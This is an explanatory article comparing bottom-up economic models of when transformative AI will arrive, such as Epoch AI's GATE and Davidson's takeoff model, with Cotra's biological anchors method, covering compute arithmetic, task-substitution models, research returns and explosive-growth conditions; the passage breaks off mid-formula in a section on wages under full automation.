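# Economic models of when transformative AI will arrive, compared with biological anchors

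## What a timeline model calculates, and the economics behind it

An AI timeline model calculates the year in which artificial intelligence will be able to do most human work. Forecasters use two main methods. In the biological anchors method, which dates from 2020, they estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine as capable as a person, using the human brain and its evolution as a guide, and then work out when a developer could afford that much. In a bottom-up economic model, they project investment, computing power, automation and output year by year, with each affecting the next. Both methods are meant to predict when transformative AI will arrive, which is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each model has its own test for when that has happened.

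Many forecasts instead predict the arrival of "artificial general intelligence", a system that can do whatever a person can. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that work is the better measure. It is unclear whether a general system would have to surpass the median person or every person, and a set of narrow programs could change the world before a single general one exists.

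### Distance and speed

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A figure in FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 FLOP each second and cost about $30,000 at the time of *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed for a hundred days would perform nearly 10^26 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10^32 is six OOMs more than 10^26.

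Every timeline model needs a requirement (the compute that would be enough to train the AI in question) and a starting point (the largest training run so far). Dividing the gap between them by the rate at which training runs grow gives the time until a training run meets the requirement.

Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement is 10^32 FLOP and the largest run to date used 10^26, so the distance is six orders of magnitude (OOMs). The size of a run, adjusted for the quality of its algorithms, is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP per dollar and by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because these quantities multiply, their growth rates in OOMs add. If spending doubles every year (0.30 OOMs), FLOP per dollar doubles every two years (0.15 OOMs a year) and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year (0.30 OOMs), the total speed is 0.75 OOMs a year and the requirement is met in eight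 years. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same arithmetic, distance divided by average speed, to calculate the time between partial and full automation.

As Epoch AI explained in a 2022 guide to the anchors method, the forecaster first estimates the compute requirement, then separately extrapolates trends in spending, prices and algorithms to see when a developer can meet it. An economic model replaces those trends with equations. Once AI can do some of the work, it adds to output, which pays for more chips, and it may add to research, which improves chips and algorithms. The rate of progress then depends on how much progress has already been made, so dividing the remaining distance by a fixed rate doesn't give the arrival date. A computer has to step through the years one at a time.

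### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical FLOP multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a base year. Suppose the best methods of 2020 need 10^24 FLOP to train a model to some test score, and a new algorithm needs half as much. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP with the new algorithm can do what would have taken 2 × 10^24 with the old methods, so the run counts as 2 × 10^24 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. It is equally correct to leave the run unadjusted and halve the requirement it is compared with, because the gap in orders of magnitude is the same. Either way, the comparison is meaningful only if both numbers use the same base year.

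The studies behind GATE found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed benchmark accuracy every 9 to 16 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure for language models. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, which is a halving about every nine months.

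Comparisons between individual models are a rougher guide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain in one month is implausibly fast, so most of the gap probably reflects differences between the two companies.

A single multiplier is also a simplification, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C), which can change with C. If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one matches its performance with C/f(C). They trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and of the older LSTM network. The transformer was 7.9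 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, and they estimated an advantage of about 77 times for the compute in use in 2017. Most of the smaller improvements they tried had much the same multiplier at every size. An efficiency figure therefore depends on the scale and on the older algorithm used as the baseline. Epoch AI concedes that GATE, which uses one multiplier for all scales, doesn't capture this.

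Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a model adjusts its internal parameters to fit data. This happens only once, and the finished model can then run in any number of copies. Inference is running the finished model, and each use requires more compute. The two are partly interchangeable. GATE estimates that ten to a hundred times more inference compute can substitute for about ten times more training compute, though only over a range of a few orders of magnitude.

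### Work as a range of tasks

An economic model also needs to describe an AI that can do part of the world's work, which economists do by dividing work into tasks. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2020), presents a version that goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira in 1998. Production is a continuous range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, and machines can do those up to some point, which is the automated share. GATE orders the tasks from easiest to hardest for AI and keeps the range fixed, although a real economy invents new tasks as old ones disappear.

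The usual formula for combining tasks into output is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With two equally important tasks, done in quantities A and B, it is

output = (½ · A^ρ + ½ · B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each quantity to the power ρ, takes the average, and then undoes the power. The result is a kind of average of A and B that stays close to the smaller one when ρ is low and moves toward the larger one as ρ rises. GATE uses the same logic, but with an integral over the whole row of tasks instead of two terms.

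The substitution parameter ρ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers raise the quantity of one good relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%.

Food is Trammell and Korinek's example of a good with σ below 1. People cannot eat furniture, so when food was much scarcer, its price was high enough that they spent a larger share of their income on it. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, the extreme case, because an extra left shoe is useless without a right one. Factory-made and handmade goods have a σ above 1. A factory chair does most of what a handmade chair does, and as factory goods became plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them. When σ is exactly 1, the shares stay the same however plentiful either good becomes.

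The difference is large once one quantity runs far ahead of the other. Let A and B both start at 1, so that output is 1, and let machines raise A to 100 while B stays where it was:

| σ | ρ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | minus infinity | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 (in the limit) | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 |

The same hundredfold increase doubles output in one row and multiplies it by thirty in another. GATE permits only negative values of ρ, on the view that the tasks in an economy are poor substitutes for one another, as food and furniture are.

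This σ describes substitution between tasks. Within a single automated task, GATE treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, adding AI workers to human workers to get the amount of the task that gets done. An AI that can do a task therefore replaces people in it completely, and the difficulty lies in the tasks it cannot do.

### More tasks, and more workers per task

Automation can increase output in two ways: AI can become able to do more tasks (the extensive margin), or more AI workers can do each task that is already automated (the intensive margin). Training mostly affects the extensive margin, since a larger training run gives a more capable model. Inference affects the intensive margin, and can also let a model do tasks slightly beyond its training.

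GATE measures the second margin in "digital workers". One digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one person. The number of digital workers on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person's output. If matching one person takes 10^15 effective FLOP per second, and the economy assigns the task 10^21, the task has a million digital workers.

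The two margins behave very differently when σ is 0.5. Suppose each task initially has one unit of labour, so that output is 1. AI then takes over half of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the other half, which now has two units of labour per task. If AI also supplies two units per task on its half, output doubles to 2. If the number of digital workers then rises a hundredfold, labour per automated task goes from 2 to 200, labour per human task stays at 2, and output rises to just under 4. The hundredfold increase roughly doubles output, no more than automating half the tasks did, because the tasks that only people can do limit output.

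The example depends on displaced workers being able to change jobs. If they stayed idle, the human tasks would remain at 1 and final output would be about half as large.

### The research equation

The remaining piece is progress in hardware and algorithms. An anchors forecast extends past trends. The economic models mostly adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in productivity generally. In one common form it is

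growth rate of efficiency = θ · R^λ · E^(−β)

where E is efficiency (FLOP per dollar for hardware, or effective FLOP per physical FLOP for algorithms), R is research input, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Research input may be a number of researchers or a sum of money.

The exponent λ describes how research output changes when more people work at once. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. The exponent β describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. When β is positive, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, as if the easiest ideas had already been found, so constant research effort produces ever slower growth. If β were negative, discoveries would help later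 ones so much that growth would speed up without any added effort.

Steady progress therefore needs a growing research effort, and the ratio λ/β determines how fast that effort must grow. The growth rate of efficiency stays constant when the rise in R^λ exactly cancels the fall in E^(−β), which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research input. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. (On a path of steady growth, cumulative and yearly input double at the same pace.) If the returns are 2, doubling cumulative research input quadruples efficiency.

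Researchers try to measure this ratio. *Estimating Idea Production* describes a simple method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, before proposing alternatives. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek report an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to a β of 3.1. With λ at 1, each doubling of research would then yield only about a third of a doubling in productivity. The yield for a particular technology may be much higher or lower.

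Returns to research matter most once AI does the research itself. Suppose AI supplies all of the research input, R, and R rises in proportion to E because better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips. The growth rate then varies as E^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, returns exceed 1 and growth accelerates with no new people, chips or money. If returns are below 1, growth slows even with every researcher automated. The calculation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of these chips could weaken the feedback loop.

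### Where human labour enters

The biological anchors method includes human labour in its definition of transformative AI, but its formula for the training requirement has no term for workers or tasks. The formula contains only properties of the model and its training, such as the operations the model performs and the data it needs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the report that introduced the method, does discuss jobs. In it, Ajeya Cotra guessed that models with fairly simple training could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer-service calls. But the method assumes that a model trained on enough compute can replace enough labour to transform the economy, so any uncertainty about that replacement has to be included in the estimate of how much compute is required.

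The economic models include labour in their equations. Davidson's model has three CES functions, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, covering goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes human labour, capital and effective compute as inputs, and the results determine the capital, compute and automation available at the start of the next time step. In GATE, people and digital workers both produce goods, but the input to research is money, and the model does not count human and AI researchers separately. Epoch AI suggests that anyone who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck should lower λ.

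## Biological anchors: dating AI by the compute of the brain (2020–2022)

Forecasters were comparing computers with brains long before 2020. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then extrapolated the price of computing to find when a machine could match the brain. He expected a supercomputer to do so by about 2010. Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning in 2005 to predict human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted it for the late 2020s.

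These forecasts dealt mainly with the hardware needed to run a mind. About ten H100 chips, costing some $300,000, would be enough by the estimate Cotra later used. Most of her 2020 report is about estimating the cost of training, which is far higher.

### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP each second. She multiplies this by ten because AI designs in 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain, so a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words.

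Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. A typical neural network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and a model that kept pace with human speech and reactions would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. These ranges give her an estimate of about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

A model with more parameters also needs more training examples. The full formula is

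training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

where F is FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K · P^α is the number of examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to run, in subjective seconds, before one example gives useful feedback.

Cotra tries the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, which could explain why nobody had done it.

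Effective horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a research project might work for months before anyone could tell whether it had done well. H multiplies everything else in the formula, so a horizon of a year requires about a million times as much compute as one of 32 seconds.

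Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how people learn. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and existing training methods fell far short of that. OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Humans probably owe their efficiency to natural selection, which takes at least a generation to favour one design over another.

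On the other hand, developers might shorten the horizon by, for example, rewarding a model for each step a human supervisor approves of, or breaking a long problem into short pieces of reasoning. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played very well after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra made six estimates of the training requirement, which varied in horizon and in how they used the brain as a guide. All six assumed 2020 algorithms, and she gave each a probability of being the right one.

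| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network somewhat larger than a brain, horizon around 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Same running cost, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network as above, horizon around 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
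| Long horizon | Neural network as above, horizon around a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The three neural network anchors come from the formula. With central values for its inputs and a horizon of nine hours, the formula gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor is several times lower because she used a probability distribution for each input.

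The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP per second over a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models need much more data than people (GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read) and partly because babies are born with some useful expectations about the world. She then ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of DeepMind's AlphaStar training run, and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP, because some company would probably have built the system already if so little compute were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

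The genome anchor has the same long horizons as evolution but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Cotra was sceptical of it because a mouse's genome is about the same size. By the same reasoning, the model that learns video games would have cost only a little over $2 million, and researchers who had been trying to build such models should have succeeded.

The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^21 animals alive at any one time and by 10^4 FLOP per second per animal. The last figure is for a nematode worm, because tiny animals were so numerous that they determined the average.

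Each anchor is a wide distribution, and Cotra combined them according to their weights. The three anchors that require the least compute together have 35% of the probability, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the median of the combined distribution is close to the medium-horizon estimate. In the 10% of cases where none of the anchors is enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

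David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was this "ecumenical" mixing of anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

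### When a developer could afford it

The other half of the method is a forecast of how much compute a developer could buy. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms, with her reasons for each.

She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years after that. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades. But she expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips specialised for AI, and thought new technologies such as optical computing might eventually restore some of the earlier pace. She thought the hardware forecast was the part of her work most likely to be "knowably mistaken", especially after 2040.

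She assumed that spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion by 2025. She reasoned that by 2040 a large technology company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a project to build transformative AI, of which about $100 billion might pay for the final training run. That implies spending would double roughly every two years, although the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar list 2.5 years for her model. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

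To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best image classifier of 2019 could match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, because researchers can optimise directly for an image test but have no such test for transformative AI. She also capped the total improvement at a factor of 100 for the anchors that required the least compute and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. She said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

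### One anchor worked through to a date

The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra assumes that this requirement halves every two years and falls by a factor of 1,000 at most, so at a steady rate it reaches its minimum of 3 × 10^31 FLOP in 2040.

In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If spending doubles and prices halve every 2.5 years, each does so six times by 2040. The largest training run is then 4,096 times bigger, at about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, and costs $64 billion, but it is still 18 times smaller than required. Five more years add a factor of 16, which brings the run to 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP and its cost to $256 billion, still below the spending ceiling. The largest affordable run meets the requirement during 2045.

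The same arithmetic gives about 2036 for the short-horizon anchor and the early 2060s for the long-horizon one. A millionfold difference in the assumed horizon moves the date by less than thirty years because affordable compute grows so quickly.

### The results and the 2022 revision

The full model does this for the whole range of requirements and produces a probability for each year. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report that, with Cotra's best guesses, the chance that the necessary compute is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra (2022) wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that in 2020 she had estimated roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

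Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting probabilities of transformative AI by 2036, which are 2% in the conservative case, 18% with her best guesses and 45% in the aggressive case. The conservative median was 2090. When she released the draft, she described the estimates in *Draft report on AI timelines* as "very much in flux".

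In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar explain that her original price came from renting an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2018, and the newer A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use more of their chips' capacity. These corrections raised her 2025 estimate from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. She slightly lowered her expectations for spending, because a fall in technology shares had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 look less likely.

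In the worked example, the new hardware figure moves the date from 2045 to 2041. Hardware therefore accounts for perhaps four of the ten years, and the rest must come from other inputs or from her judgement outside the model.

### What counts as transformative, and the missing labour market

Cotra counts AI as transformative if it raises the economy's growth rate tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. If someone had trained a transformative model in 2020, the world economy would have doubled by about 2024. She describes two ways AI could raise growth this much. It could take over a wide range of jobs, which would require it to be a fairly close substitute for any given worker, or it could speed up research so much that some other technology transformed the economy a few years later.

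Neither of these is part of the calculation. The supply side has no term for labour, and nor does the formula for the training requirement. The supply side's inputs are the price of compute, the size and growth of the largest training budget, the GDP of the largest economy and the rate at which algorithms improve. Two economists who agree on every input would get the same date from the model, even if one thinks that automating 90% of tasks would transform the economy and the other thinks the remaining 10% would be a severe bottleneck. They could express their disagreement only by changing the training requirement, for instance by giving more weight to the long-horizon anchor.

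Cotra discusses complementarity between people and machines but doesn't quantify it. She suggests that AI could do parts of a job, such as a venture capitalist's assessment of new companies, and leave the long-running professional relationships to people. Training AI for those parts might not need long horizons. In a footnote she adds that automation creates new work, so automating a given percentage of today's labour would reduce employment by much less.

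GDP's only role in the model is to limit spending, and it grows by 3% a year until 2100 whatever AI does. So in the model, an AI that could do half of all office work would not bring in extra money for chips or speed up research on algorithms. The forecast is probably too late if partial automation is valuable, but it is too early if human labour still limits economic output after AI passes every cognitive test.

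### Objections and replies

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in late 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the debate, paraphrases part of his complaint as being that people keep publishing estimates inspired by biology, and that another one will put AI thirty years away when it is really two years away. He also expected a new way of building AI, so different that nobody could represent it as a steady improvement in the efficiency of old methods. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, so AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

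Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI. She had estimated when one expensive route would become affordable, and a cheaper route might well appear before then. The reply is fair, but in making it Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's median could be too late. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, without the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, but that he had been right to expect AI before 2050.

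The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate structure of Cotra's model concealed a simple assumption, that Moore's law (the long-run improvement in chips) would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, even a rerun of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one was still useful for calculating a date. Nostalgebraist had also pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers. That criticism has held up better, since later measurements found much faster progress than Cotra had assumed.

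Changing a few inputs can move the result by decades. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about hardware, spending and algorithms. Their median answers implied that compute prices would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. Replacing Cotra's numbers with these moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. However, the superforecasters underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022.

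The training requirement can move the date just as far in the other direction. In a comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he could get a median of about 2030 by replacing only Cotra's distribution of training requirements with one he found reasonable. Cotra's weights are judgements, and no experiment available in 2020 could have shown which weights were right.

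Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident. It has a distribution for the requirement but single fixed values for important rates, including the halving times for prices and algorithms. In the worked example, if the requirement halved every year instead of every two years, with no limit on the total improvement, the date would move from 2045 to about 2037. If each rate had a range, the model would give more probability to both early and late dates. Cotra's conservative and aggressive cases partly make up for this by showing how much the answer varies, but she doesn't give the probability of each case.

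Karnofsky accepted many of the criticisms but still defended the method. In his introductory article *Forecasting transformative AI*, he reported that the technical reviewers found the treatment of horizon length the most contentious part, and that some thought it too conservative. He also noted Cotra's view that the model was probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than fifty years away.

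Karnofsky's main defence was that the model is useful for setting bounds on the date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. But Cotra projected that by 2060 a developer could afford some of the largest training runs anyone had suggested might be necessary. Since developers would also have had forty years to solve the other problems, he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

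He put the probability at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, and two in three by 2100. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the 2036 figure above 50%.

The argument supports the late bound better than the early one. Very large amounts of affordable compute are a good reason to doubt that AI will take until 2100, whatever the right anchor is. An early bound requires confidence that nobody will find a method that needs less compute and that progress won't speed up, and the model contains no evidence on either point. Karnofsky thought the model somewhat understated the chance of transformative AI by 2036, because profitable AI products could attract investment that improves chips and algorithms, which could lead to more profitable products.

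## When substitution for labour speeds up growth: the economists' models (2018–2025)

While Cotra was estimating the cost of training, growth economists were modelling how output changes when machines replace workers, which her method left out. Most of their models calculate how fast the economy would grow if AI could do a given kind of work, but don't predict when it will be able to.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, presents one of the most influential models. In it, machines take over tasks one by one, and because σ is below 1, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that still need people. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live performances and other services that are hard to mechanise keep getting more expensive. In *Explosive Growth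 from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu point out that growth in such a model can stay low even when machines do nearly all tasks.

Trammell and Korinek write the model as a single equation. If machines can do a share f of the tasks, firms spread K units of capital evenly over that share and L workers evenly over the rest:

output = [f · (K/f)^ρ + (1 − f) · (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Automating more tasks (a higher f) spreads capital more thinly and puts more workers on each remaining human task. It therefore affects output as making workers more productive would. When capital is plentiful, automating a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year produces steady growth. This may explain how a long history of automation has coincided with growth of about 2% a year.

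### The limit that human tasks set

Suppose AI can do unlimited work on the automated tasks. Because ρ is negative, the first term in the equation shrinks to zero as K grows, which leaves

output = [(1 − f) · (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L · (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Before automation, output was L. Since (1 − ρ)/ρ is equal to −1/(1 − σ), effective labour can rise by a factor of at most

(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

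If ρ is −0.65, σ is about 0.61 and the exponent is about −2.54. Automating half of all tasks then raises output by at most 2^2.54, or 5.8 times, and automating 90% raises it by at most 10^2.54, or 345 times. If σ is 0.2, the exponent is −1.25 and the limits are 2.4 times and 18 times.

| σ | Limit with half of tasks automated | Limit with 90% automated | Limit with 90% automated and displaced workers idle |
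|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 5.8 | 345 | 35 |
| 0.87 | 207 | 49 million | 4.9 million |

Each value in the last column is a tenth of the one before it, because automating 90% of tasks leaves ten times as many workers for each remaining task if everyone can move to those tasks. At low values of σ, most of the gain comes from workers moving.

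The limit generously assumes an unlimited supply of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI supplied nine times as much work as people on each task, even complete automation would raise output only tenfold. They estimate that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million digital workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its highest level in any previous year, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count. A one-off rise can meet this test if it happens quickly. In their example, ρ is −1 and people are still needed for 10% of tasks, so output can rise a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if that rise took less than about 17 years, or if the eighteenfold rise at σ = 0.2 took less than about 11. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments for explosive growth, because adoption could be slow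 and nobody knows what share of tasks would still need people.

### Conditions for explosive growth

The other arguments concern growth that sustains itself. In the simplest case, capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour in production:

output = A · K + B · L

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A stays constant, machines build more machines and output grows exponentially without any new workers. If A rises, so does the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

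Accumulating capital can sustain long-run growth even when capital is an imperfect substitute for labour. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain that long-run growth requires technological progress if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1 or less. If the elasticity is above some threshold higher than 1, which depends on the other parameters, accumulating capital is enough. They expect growth to rise towards the rate at which general-purpose computing expands, historically 20–30% a year.

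Land, energy and minerals could slow this down. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% and machines could do everything else, each 1% of technological progress would produce about 20% growth, compared with 1.5% when only capital accumulates and receives a third of income. This constraint would rule out ever-accelerating growth from production alone, but growth would still be more than ten times faster. A resource that became irreplaceable would limit growth much more.

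Automating research but not production has less certain effects. Returns to research across the whole economy are about a third, which is too low for growth to accelerate indefinitely. According to Trammell and Korinek, fully automating research would cause a temporary burst of growth, then raise long-run growth in technology from a third of population growth to half of it. Returns in semiconductors are about 5, which is high enough for a growth explosion if semiconductor research needs nothing from other industries. But research may also need information that only real economic activity produces, in which case even a million virtual scientists would have to wait for it.

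Automating production and research together makes the condition much easier to meet. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A · K^γ, where K includes machines, computers and AI workers, and A is technology. Growth accelerates without limit if

returns to research + γ > 1

With returns of 0.32, growth explodes only if γ is above 0.68. The usual argument is that γ should be about 1, because a second identical factory with an identical AI workforce would double output. If production still needs people and σ is 1, γ is only capital's share of income, roughly a third. Returns and γ then add up to about 0.65, which is below 1, so growth doesn't explode.

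Erdil and Besiroglu also work out a case with no technological progress at all. If AI can replace workers generally, output grows by more than 30% a year when

cost of a digital worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at $15,000, using hardware prices of the time and 10^15 FLOP per second for the human brain, the same central figure that Cotra used. Saving 20% of output would then be enough, and Western countries have often done that. If the brain's figure were 10^16, however, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The estimate of the brain is therefore as important here as in the anchors method, but it determines the cost of running AI and not of training it. The calculation leaves out robots, which would add to the cost, and future falls in hardware prices, which would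 reduce it.

Regulation could still prevent explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think it probably won't, because governments would give up so much wealth and military power by holding AI back. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution but failed to keep its technology at home. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

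### Output and wages during the transition

Partial automation can raise wages, and further automation can lower them again. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the economy has one unit of labour and four units of capital, with a unit of either doing the same amount of any automated task. The equation for output then gives these results:

| Automated share | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
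| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, workers gain because machines lower the price of the other tasks. But as people crowd into fewer tasks, their work becomes less scarce. When 80% of tasks are automated, every task gets the same amount of work, and beyond that some people have to compete directly with machines. Automating more tasks then no longer raises output, although adding machines does. With nine units of capital instead of four, the economy would reach this point at 90%. The path of wages depends on whether automation or capital grows faster.

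Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study this race between automation and capital in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). According to Trammell and Korinek, if automation keeps outpacing capital, machines and people become perfect substitutes at the margin before machines can do every task, and growth then comes from building more machines. In a scenario that Korinek and Suh fitted to economic data, the share of tasks that are automated reaches 100% at a fixed date. Wages rise, then fall, then stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but are less sure about the fall, because models that fit past data equally well can imply very different wages after full automation.

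Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the end of this process without assuming a CES function. He supposes that AI can do any kind of work, including physical work, given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality, which the economy can grow without expanding. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, and output approaches

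output = A · (Q + H) + N

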